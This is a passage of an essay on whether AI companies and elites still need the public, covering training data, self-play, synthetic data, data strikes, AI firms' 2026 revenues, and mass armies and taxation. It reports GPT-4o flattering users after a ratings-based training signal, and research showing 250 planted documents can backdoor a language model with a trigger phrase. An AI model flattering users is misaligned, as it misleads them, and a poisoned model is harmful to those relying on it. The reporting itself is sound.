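This work has since moved toward specialists. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well models answer medical questions, OpenAI had 262 physicians write more than 48,000 criteria for scoring the answers. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers and other experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying these experts more than $1.5 million a day.

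Finally, developers learn from their users' conversations. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined six leading American developers and found that all of them appeared to train on chats by default. In late 2025, OpenAI trained on individual ChatGPT users' chats unless they switched this off, and on business customers' chats only if they agreed. Google used Gemini conversations to improve its services, and human reviewers read some of them. Anthropic had generally not trained on consumers' chats, but that autumn it asked users to choose, with training switched on by default. It would keep chats for up to five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they refused.

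A chat log that a company keeps after answering the user's question is behavioral surplus in Zuboff's sense. The company can learn from it what people want from an AI system and where the system fails them, which it can't learn from books. But this data can mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to this behavior.

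### Practice that a program can score

Developers can avoid some of this dependence by giving a model problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. Nobody has to write or rate solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method alone had raised a model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 16 to 71 percent.

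People still had to supply the problems and the correct answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to remove that step too by having one model set problems for itself. The problems concern short computer programs. Each has three parts, a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it, and the model has to work out a part it cannot see. Training repeats the following cycle:

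1. The model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input.
2. A computer runs the program. It discards the problem if the program crashes, uses forbidden functions or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise it records the output as the correct answer.
3. The model tries to solve the problem several times. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
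4. The computer checks the solutions, again by running code.
5. Training rewards the model both for correct solutions and for having set a useful problem.

The reward for setting a problem depends on *s*, the share of attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1.

The model earns 0.75 for setting a problem that it then solves in two of eight attempts, 0.125 for one it solves in seven, and nothing for one it always or never solves. The rule favors problems the model can solve only occasionally, so the problems should become harder as the model improves.

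The researchers gave the model one starting example, a program that returns its input, and thought even this was unnecessary. Training raised the best-known version's average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model was trained only on code.

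The name *Absolute Zero* describes only this last stage of training. Zhao and colleagues began with Qwen2.5, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba had pretrained on up to 18 trillion tokens. These models could already read, reason a little and write programs. The benefit varied with the starting model. The smallest Qwen coding model gained 5.7 points and the largest 13.2, while a Llama model gained 3.2, less than it gained from a method that used problems from people. Self-play seems to develop abilities that a model has already partly acquired from human text.

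Some systems have learned without any human examples. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, became the strongest player of chess and Go by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. The rules of these games determine who has won, but no program can determine whether a letter of condolence is kind or a lawyer's advice is wise. Developers can use another AI system to judge such things. *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, replaced human ratings of harmfulness with those of a model given a written list of principles. This reduces the need for new human ratings, but the model can recognize harm only because it learned from what people wrote about it.

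### Learning from other models

Synthetic data, which is training data produced by AI models or simulations, could also replace text from people. Microsoft said synthetic data made up 40 percent of the training data for Phi-4, a small model from December 2024. Phi-4 did better than GPT-4o, the larger model that generated much of that data, on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. To make the synthetic data, Microsoft's researchers started with web pages, books and code by people and used AI to turn them into exercises, explanations and dialogues.

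Training AI models on other models' output can make them worse with each generation. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and continued for several generations. Each model missed some of the rarer words and facts, so the next couldn't learn them, and errors accumulated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original articles in every round, the damage was minor.

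This experiment led to many predictions that AI would ruin itself as its output filled the web. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't throw away their old data. For a simple statistical model, they proved how much this matters. Let *E* be the error after one generation. After *n* generations it is

*n* × *E* if new synthetic data replaces all the old data, and

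*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if the synthetic data is added to the old data.

The first quantity grows forever. After 100 generations it is 100 times *E*. The second never reaches 1.65 times *E*, however many generations follow.

Whether building AI still needs people's data is not settled. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed that under some conditions, if even 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, adding more data may eventually stop improving the model. This analysis assumes that nobody corrects for the synthetic data's poor quality, but in practice developers filter it, for example by keeping only code that passes its tests. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) found that training on a mixture of one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text could reach the same accuracy five to ten times faster than training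 on ordinary text alone. Rephrased text on its own did not have this advantage.

Synthetic data therefore works well when added to a large store of human text, but rather badly when it replaces that text. A developer that copied the web before it began filling with chatbot output has a collection of human text that later competitors will find hard to match.

### What people can still withdraw

AI companies can need humanity's past writing without needing people to keep writing. People can't take back what they have already written, just as a striking union can't take back the work its members did last year. Web archives contain billions of pages, and developers have their own copies. If everyone stopped writing tomorrow, companies could continue to train on what they had.

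A trained model also keeps working if its users leave. Facebook would be worthless within weeks if all its users left, but a language model would answer questions about chemistry or French grammar as well as before, though its knowledge of the world would gradually become outdated.

| What people supply | Can they withdraw it? | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Text that developers have already copied | Hardly ever | Nothing, but developers don't need to replace it |
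| New articles, posts and code | Yes, by not publishing or by shutting out crawlers | Licensed archives, users' chats, synthetic text |
| Chats and ratings | Yes, by opting out or leaving | Other users, paid raters, AI judges |
| Expert work | Yes, by refusing contracts | Other experts, problems that a program can score |

Legal action occasionally gives people recourse over data that a company has already used. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that deleting one's data achieves little unless the company also retrains or deletes the models that learned from it. It cites a 2021 case in which the FTC made a company delete its customers' photos and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them. When authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the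 pirated files. But it kept its models, and the authors gained no control over what it did next.

New writing is already becoming scarcer in some places, even without an organized strike. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Programmers were presumably asking ChatGPT instead. This left OpenAI and its competitors with fewer new public answers, but OpenAI gained private records of what programmers ask and whether the suggested code worked, which its competitors couldn't see.

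Whittaker and AI Now's case for continuity is strongest on data. Tech Policy Press' *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before It's Too Late* argues that a shortage of online text favors companies with large archives and a steady supply of new data from their own users. If public text runs short, the company with the most users gains an advantage and a reason to keep them talking.

### Data strikes

The computer scientists Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and their colleagues define "data leverage" as the power people have because computing technologies depend on their data. People can use this power by withholding or deleting data (a "data strike"), supplying misleading data, or giving their data to a company's competitor.

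The early research studied recommendation systems, which suggest films or products based on what other people liked. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes against such systems. According to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*, the researchers' plan for wrecking Netflix's recommendations needed about 30 percent of its users, some 55 million people, to delete their data. No protest against a platform has come close to that share.

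The number is so high because each additional piece of data helps less than the one before. The same is true of language models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that the part of a model's error due to limited data is proportional to *D*^(−0.28), where *D* is the number of tokens. Removing 30 percent of the data would increase that part by about 10 percent (0.7^(−0.28) ≈ 1.1), and removing 1 percent would increase it by about 0.3 percent. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, this part is already a small share of the total error, so the developer might not notice the difference.

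That calculation assumes that the strikers' data resembles everyone else's. Vincent and colleagues suggest that a smaller strike could do more damage if it recruited the most active contributors or concentrated on one subject, such as one film genre. A group that supplied nearly all the data of some kind would have the best chance of succeeding, but it would have to control every copy. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, refused to sell its recordings of the Māori language to outside companies. OpenAI nevertheless trained Whisper, its speech-recognition system, on more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from the web.

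People who change their data may need far fewer allies than people who withhold it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) examines fans who try to promote a musician by placing a song at carefully chosen points in their playlists. In the simulations, fans who controlled less than 0.01 percent of the training data could greatly increase how often the system recommended the song. Deliberate damage can also take very little data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The number was about the same for models of very different sizes, even though the larger ones had trained on far more clean text.

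But sabotage is a poor basis for bargaining. The protesters would have to reveal enough to make their threat believable, which would help the developer find and remove the bad documents. They might also break the law or harm other people who rely on the system. A developer that feared sabotage would also rely less on the public and more on licensed archives and its own synthetic data.

Giving data to a competitor has fewer of these problems. Vincent and Hecht call this conscious data contribution in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* People who left ChatGPT for Claude in early 2026 did this if they let Anthropic train on their chats. But it works only if a suitable competitor exists, and it strengthens one AI company to weaken another.

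### Shutting out the crawlers

Website owners can refuse AI crawlers on behalf of many writers at once. Most sites have a file called robots.txt, which tells crawlers which pages they may visit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) studied the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. In a single year, the owners of sites representing about 5 percent of C4's text had closed them completely to AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was 28 percent.

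A robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that lets sites charge AI crawlers for each visit. A month later it accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get past such blocks, which Perplexity disputed. As with Apple's tracking prompt, refusal became much more effective once a large intermediary made it the default and could enforce it.

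Google was harder for publishers to refuse. In 2025 a publisher could tell it not to train Gemini on its pages. But Google used its ordinary search crawler to gather material for the AI summaries above its search results, so a publisher that blocked the crawler would also disappear from search. Publishers who needed readers from Google had to let it use their articles in summaries that might make visiting their sites unnecessary. This supports AI Now's point about reach, because Google's control over how people find things lets it obtain data on terms that a new AI company couldn't demand.

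Blocking doesn't affect pages that developers copied years ago, but it can limit access to news, prices, new laws and new software, which an AI assistant has to look up to give a current answer. Publishers can stop supplying this material at any time. Self-play can't replace it, because it doesn't produce facts about recent events, such as who won an election.

### Who could bargain

Individual users have very little leverage over the making of AI. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a reporter who spent six miserable weeks trying to do without the technology giants, and the companies didn't notice. Developers wouldn't notice one person opting out of training on her chats either, although opting out takes only a minute. If a law or a company like Apple made refusal the default, developers could lose most of their chats as training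 data at once. The loss would matter to them, but they could pay people to test their models instead.

Publishers have more leverage because they are few enough to negotiate, they own copyrights, and a court can enforce their refusal. But even this leverage seems modest, judging by the prices AI companies pay. According to AI Now Institute, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend $300 billion on data centers and related infrastructure for AI in 2025. Google's reported annual payment to Reddit is one five-thousandth of that. Reddit was also unusually valuable, because few other archives contain so many people answering each other's questions. A newspaper whose reporting overlaps with that of ten others can ask for less unless they all refuse together, and antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing to that.

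The data that developers now find hardest to get elsewhere comes from specialists. A physician who can tell a plausible diagnosis from a correct one is worth paying by the hour, and a developer would notice if all of its physicians quit. But specialists work separately, often through agencies that can recruit replacements in other countries, and their contracts can end at short notice. In September 2025, Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who had been rating and improving Gemini's answers had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some had feared that their ratings were training an AI system to do the rating.

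That fear points to a weakness in the specialists' position. A nurse's work has to be done again for each patient, but once a physician has written a good set of scoring criteria, the developer can use it millions of times. She can charge again only for knowledge the model still lacks. Developers will need new experts as long as they want to enter new fields, and those experts can ask for good money, but the ones who taught the previous model have much less knowledge left to withhold.

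## Whether AI companies still need the public as customers

An AI company that has all the data it can use still has to pay for chips, electricity and data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent more than $38 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This money comes from subscribers, advertisers, businesses, governments and investors, and the companies need the public as customers only to the extent that the public supplies it.

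### Who pays for AI

OpenAI has a much larger audience. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays press reports, partly from an unnamed source, about a presentation OpenAI gave to investors in November. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, and its operating loss was $10.9 billion. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users. These figures imply that it had nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, more than a billion of whom paid nothing.

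Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has more revenue than OpenAI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives its revenue for the same quarter as $16.96 billion and its operating loss as $567 million, based on unaudited accounts in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The revenue gap may be smaller than it looks. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, points out that Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

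OpenAI's revenue shifted toward businesses during 2026. Early in the year, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that about 60 percent came from consumers and 40 percent from businesses, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. By November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying that most of the revenue came from businesses.

Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research page, summarizes the company's prospectus. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21 percent of revenue. The rest came from customers who pay for how much they use its models. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the past year. They spent $2.2 million each on average and supplied 74 percent of that year's revenue. The remainder came from some 40 million smaller customers, who averaged about $230 each.

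| Who pays | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Individual subscribers | Less than half of revenue | Part of the 21 percent that comes from subscriptions, which businesses also buy |
| Advertisers | About 6 percent of revenue | Nothing |
| Businesses | More than half of revenue | Most of the revenue |
| Governments | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Investors | $122 billion in one round in early 2026 | $81 billion from its first public sale of shares in late 2026 |

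OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming more alike. OpenAI has moved toward businesses, while subscriptions have grown as a share of Anthropic's revenue, from about 17 percent in 2025, judging by figures in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Governments probably pay AI companies much less than their other customers do. The US Department of Defense's 2025 contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic were worth up to $200 million each, which is less than half a percent of OpenAI's current annual revenue.

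Investors matter far more, especially to OpenAI, whose customers covered just under half of its operating costs in the third quarter, compared with about 97 percent for Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* describes OpenAI's $122 billion round as the largest in Silicon Valley's history. OpenAI said it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. That would cover about three years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate.

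Semafor's *Why OpenAI’s slowdown isn’t as bad as it looks* argues that OpenAI needs users more than sales for now, because a chatbot that connected people's whole digital lives could compete with Apple and Google. On this view, investors are paying to keep OpenAI's billion non-paying users until it builds a business around them, as investors did for Google before it found a way to profit from its search logs.

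### Advertising and memory

OpenAI started part of that business in February 2026, when it began showing advertisements to Americans on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan. Sam Altman had earlier called advertising an undesirable last resort. Annualized advertising revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, reached $100 million within two months. By December, the company said, it was $3 billion, an amount Google makes from advertising in less than four days.

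ChatGPT's advertising brings in less than $3 a year for each user who doesn't pay. Facebook earned about $112 per user in the United States and Canada in 2018. OpenAI hasn't yet shown advertisements to all of its users, so the comparison is unfair, but it shows how much more the company could earn from them.

OpenAI has also tried charging commission. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's new business model* describes a plan to take 4 percent of sales made through ChatGPT by merchants who use the shopping software Shopify. Few people used the shopping feature at first, and OpenAI had to rethink it. Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl commercial to keep Claude free of advertising. It gave up less potential revenue than OpenAI would have, because it had a much smaller audience to sell to advertisers.

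In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations when answering, and Google and Anthropic introduced similar features later that year. Friar wants to go further, with AI agents that run continuously and, in the words of ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans*, "maintain context over time."

Some AI companies already use an assistant's memory of its users to choose advertisements. When OpenAI began its advertising test, it said it would choose advertisements based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier responses to advertisements. It said advertisers would see only totals, not the chats. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to select advertisements and posts.

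Memory also makes it hard to say which data is behavioral surplus. If someone tells an assistant about her bad knee, the record helps the assistant suggest suitable exercises next month and helps the company sell her a knee brace.

### An assistant that people can't bear to leave

The economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis thinks this will give companies a new kind of power. In *Can we escape AI slavery?* (2026), he expects companies that sell AI subscriptions to fail because they are in an ordinary market, where competitors such as DeepSeek can offer something as good for free. He argues that the lasting money is in "cloud rent," which platforms can charge because buyers and sellers have to go through them. He calls the economy built on such rents technofeudal because platform owners collect rent much as feudal lords did.

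Varoufakis predicts that an AI assistant will soon remember everything its user has said, bought or wished for, and talk like a person. It will keep her company on good days and bad, and stop just short of recommendations it predicts would annoy her. She will become so attached that switching to a competitor's assistant would be "closer to a heart-wrenching divorce" than to finding another shop, so competition will no longer protect her. Varoufakis considers this "light years beyond mere surveillance capitalism," in which machines spied on people so that advertisers could target them.

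This understates the older account, since Zuboff's companies also steered behavior. Varoufakis adds users' attachment to the assistant. The protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o are some evidence of that attachment, but the users who protested were a tiny minority. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they tested single conversations with a stranger, not an assistant that someone confides in for years.

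Varoufakis's forecast about subscriptions has held up poorly so far. Anthropic earned almost nine times as much from them in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. OpenAI fits the forecast better, because it still spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns. Varoufakis also exaggerates how far platforms have abolished ordinary prices. His main example is the grocery-delivery company Instacart, which had tested showing shoppers different prices for the same item. But Instacart had ended the tests in December 2025, after a Consumer Reports investigation, and it denied using personal data to set the prices.

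If he is right about where AI companies' revenue will come from, they will come to need users' attention more. A company that earns its money from commissions and advertising needs people to keep asking its assistant what to buy. If the assistant did the shopping by itself, the company would need less of their attention, but it would still need their trust and money.

This greater need would not necessarily give users more leverage. In the game that Clark, Golder and Golder describe, the company would value a user's loyalty (L) more, but the value to her of leaving (E) would fall as she grew attached. If E fell below zero, the company could ignore her complaints however much it earned from her.

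Leaving an AI assistant that has stored memories about you is easier than leaving a social network, provided that companies allow those memories to be copied. A TikTok user can't bring her classmates with her when she leaves, but a ChatGPT user might be able to bring her saved memories. In March 2026 Anthropic released a tool for copying them into Claude. Copying doesn't help someone who is attached to the assistant itself.

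### What it would cost if people left

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much individuals could hurt these companies. Suppose a tenth of OpenAI's paying customers canceled, and each had been paying $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT's standard plan. OpenAI would lose

10 million × $20 × 12 = $2.4 billion a year.

Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal, so it would lose 4.8 percent of that. Some customers pay less than $20 and a few pay $200, but Brockman's statement leads to a similar answer, because if consumers supply less than half of the revenue, a tenth of them supply less than 5 percent.

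If a tenth of the people who pay nothing also left, OpenAI would lose roughly $300 million in advertising, or 0.6 percent of its revenue. It would also save the cost of answering their questions, so it might be better off at first. Facebook was never in that position, because serving an extra user cost it almost nothing.

A tenth of Anthropic's subscribers supply about 2 percent of its revenue. Its five largest clients supply about 25 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so losing one of them would reduce revenue by about 5 percent on average.

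| Who leaves | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| A tenth of OpenAI's paying individuals | About 5 percent |
| A tenth of OpenAI's non-paying users | About 0.6 percent |
| A tenth of Anthropic's subscribers | About 2 percent |
| One of Anthropic's five largest clients | About 5 percent, on average |
| All five of those clients | About 25 percent |

Over the first nine months of 2026, the five clients paid Anthropic about $8.3 billion, while its several million subscribers together paid $6.9 billion. Losing those five clients would therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue more than losing every subscriber. The clients can also leave fairly easily. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

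Some business customers have shifted their spending to a competing AI company. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Competition also forces prices down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But businesses mostly use this leverage to get cheaper and better AI. A bank that buys Claude so it can employ fewer clerks, for example, is unlikely to threaten to switch providers on the clerks' behalf.

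A single funding round is far larger than all of these losses. The $122 billion OpenAI raised would replace the $2.4 billion a year from its lost subscribers for 50 years. Anthropic had even more in reserve before its shares went on sale. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

However, investors put in money because they expect customers later. They valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, 25 times its annualized revenue. At that ratio, losing $2.4 billion in revenue would reduce the company's value by $60 billion. Users who left could therefore do far more harm by alarming investors than by canceling their payments. The actual drop would depend on whether investors expected those users to return.

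Something like this happened in late 2026 without a boycott. Consumers and businesses didn't increase their spending as OpenAI had expected, and by November its annualized revenue was nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, according to the Journal's sources. The company also cut the size of its funding round and the valuation it sought. These customers weren't organized and had made no demands, so OpenAI had a strong reason to improve its products but no particular grievance to settle.

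### Whether production needs mass consumers

A company that sells nothing to individuals can still depend on household spending. If a software firm uses Claude to write programs for a supermarket chain, some of Anthropic's revenue comes from people buying groceries. So even if AI companies could ignore their own users, business owners as a group might still need the public to have money to spend.

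Varoufakis predicts that the technofeudal economy will collapse through what he calls a "doom loop." As platforms collect more rent and pay out less in wages, people have less to spend, so ordinary companies make smaller profits and the platforms eventually have less to take from them. Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union in the 1950s, used to tell a simpler version. When a Ford manager showed him some new automatic machines and asked how he would collect union dues from them, Reuther replied that the machines wouldn't buy Fords either.

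Even if this argument is right about owners as a group, it gives no single owner a reason to keep paying wages. Suppose a company that makes 1 percent of all consumer sales lays off workers who earn $100 million a year. If those workers would have spent all their wages, 1 percent of them at the company, it saves $100 million and loses $1 million in sales. Other companies lose the remaining $99 million in sales. Every company faces the same choice, so by each acting in its own interest, they could ruin the market they all depend on. To prevent this, owners would need a government to make them all keep paying wages, or to tax them and give the money to households.

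Others deny that owners, even as a group, need mass consumption. Drago and Laine expect companies to sell to one another, an idea that goes back at least to 1905, when the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky imagined an economy in which machines had replaced every worker but one. That worker would run all the machines, which would make more machines and whatever their owners wanted to consume. Tugan-Baranovsky thought capital would keep growing without disruption. The Marxist theorist Rosa Luxemburg objected that nobody would keep building machines just to build more machines.

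The accounting supports Tugan-Baranovsky's view. Everything sold in the world goes to consumers, governments or investing companies, and every sale is also somebody's income. If wages disappear, owners and governments receive the money that workers used to get and could buy just as much with it.

In an invented example, machines worth $500 billion produce $100 billion of goods a year, and 5 percent of the machines wear out. Owners consume $10 billion of the output and the government takes $15 billion. The owners invest the other $75 billion in machines, which replaces the $25 billion that wore out and adds $50 billion. The next year, machines worth $550 billion produce $110 billion. In general,

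growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out,

which here is 0.75 × 0.20 − 0.05, or 10 percent a year. Nobody earns a wage, and nothing goes unsold.

In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, calls it a fallacy that economic activity needs human demand. He describes both people and machines as things that use up resources and supply something in return. An economy made up only of machines, he writes, could both produce and absorb a large output.

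An economy with little labor income is only one possible outcome. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines gradually become able to do harder ones. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can rise forever, and a mass consumer market survives because companies still need workers. If there is a hardest task and machines become able to do it, wages collapse, though output can keep growing as machines accumulate.

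These models of long-run growth assume that whatever people save gets invested, and Luxemburg's objection is to that assumption. If the owners in the example invested only $25 billion and kept the other $50 billion as cash, half of the output would go unsold and the machines that made it would stand idle. Investors normally build a factory because they expect to sell what it makes. To keep investing without mass consumers, owners would have to want something else on a vast scale, such as more computing power, military strength or settlements in space.

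Low wages could also slow growth by reducing investment. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff model an economy in which young workers save part of their wages and older people live off their savings. When machines push down the wages of the young, they save less, so the next generation has less capital to work with and can end up poorer. That result depends on the old spending their wealth. If a few very rich owners saved and reinvested nearly everything, as in the invented example, falling wages wouldn't hold investment back.

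Demand has moved a long way from ordinary households in the past, but that doesn't establish how far it could go. In 1944 the American government bought nearly half of the country's output. But it also needed millions of workers and soldiers, so the economy depended on the public more than ever, even though it could do without some of their spending. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the richest tenth of Americans accounted for almost half of consumer spending, although the share is much smaller in government surveys.

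AI investment still depends on expected demand from consumers, though largely indirectly. Anthropic has committed itself to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and OpenAI about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Some of the money goes back to investors. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, which has promised to buy computing from Amazon. But the companies signed these contracts because they expect paying customers, most of whom sell things to households or to other firms that do. If those customers never appear, the investment will look like a mistake rather than the start of an economy without consumers.

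Whether owners could do without mass consumption depends on whether AI can do essentially all the work, including building and repairing the machines, and on whether owners and governments would spend the money saved on wages. It also depends on how quickly the change happens. A factory that makes diapers can't easily switch to making rockets, and if wages fell quickly, AI companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments could fail before the economy adjusted. Companies that sell to households would also try to keep their market, probably by demanding government payments to their customers.

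Such a slump would give the public little leverage. People can put off buying a car or cancel a subscription, but they can't stop buying food, and a collapse in spending would hurt them long before it hurt most owners.

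## Whether rulers and employers can do without soldiers, officials and workers

Rulers and employers need soldiers, officials and workers every day. A government can survive a year of weak consumer spending, but it may not survive a week in which its soldiers refuse to leave their barracks. If depending on people has ever restrained the powerful, it should have done so in these relationships. Researchers have looked for that restraint in countries that raised mass armies, in countries that could live on oil instead of taxes, and in revolts where the police had to decide whether to shoot.

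### Armies, votes and taxes

European kings used to hire many of their soldiers, so in wartime they often had more reason to please bankers than peasants. States began to rely on conscripts in the late eighteenth century. In an abstract posted on Marginal Revolution (*Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017), the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that rulers then had to persuade the population to fight and endure war, which they did by providing public services, taking less for themselves and encouraging a shared national identity. Ticchi and Vindigni make a similar argument about the vote in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008). Conscripts fight well only if they have a reason to, so elites who needed them had to offer them something.

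The number of soldiers a state could use depended largely on transport. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, armies mostly fed themselves from the land they marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could supply such an army, and the telegraph let generals command it. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and countries with more track mobilized more of their people. Armies did not grow comparably after the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the "nation in arms." They shrank again after about 1970, which Onorato and colleagues attribute, with less confidence, to guided missiles making large numbers of men less useful. States needed millions of soldiers for little more than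 a century, and that need declined for reasons unrelated to AI.

If rulers granted rights in exchange for military service, the vote should have spread while they were conscripting. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested this with records going back to the Napoleonic Wars. Excluding countries where all men could already vote, the data contained 1,371 observations, each covering one country in one year, and 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only in wartime. It had no detectable connection with other steps toward democracy, and it didn't protect democracies from coups.

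Governments that made concessions during a war seem to have done so more in return for military service than out of fear of their own armed men. If fear had been the main reason, they should have made concessions just after a war, when the troops came home and no longer had a foreign enemy to fight. Britain's Representation of the People Act, which Parliament passed in February 1918, during the First World War, let most men vote at 21 and those who had served in the war vote at 19. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only 47 extensions in two centuries, and the wartime result depends on only some of them.

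Fear of revolution may have done more than the need for soldiers to make European governments extend the vote. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used uprisings in neighboring countries to estimate how threatened these governments felt between 1820 and 1938. They found strong evidence that this threat led governments to extend the vote, and weaker evidence that war did. A revolutionary crowd has leverage because it can do damage, even if the ruler needs nothing from it. But how much damage it can do depends on whether soldiers will fire on it, so a ruler who fears revolution still depends on soldiers.

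The evidence on taxes is stronger. Before 1914, no country with an income tax charged its richest citizens more than 10 percent, the political scientist Kenneth Scheve said in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. Among rich countries that mobilized for the First World War, the average top rate rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent, according to The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Scheve and David Stasavage's book on the subject. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) found that inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000 followed mass mobilization closely but had little to do with how many people could vote. Juliana Londoño Vélez attributes steep income tax rates to wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served, rather than to democracy, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's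 *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

Scheve and Stasavage think mass armies led to higher taxes on the rich through an argument about fairness. If the state makes poor men risk their lives while the rich stay at home and perhaps profit from the war, the rich should pay more. Slides for Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* (2015) quote David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, who said in 1914 that with millions volunteering to fight, people who couldn't fight would not "grudge a fair share of their possessions." Conscripts faced prison or worse if they refused to serve, so their leverage wasn't quite that of people who can threaten to withdraw. They won higher taxes on the rich partly because other people accepted that they deserved them.

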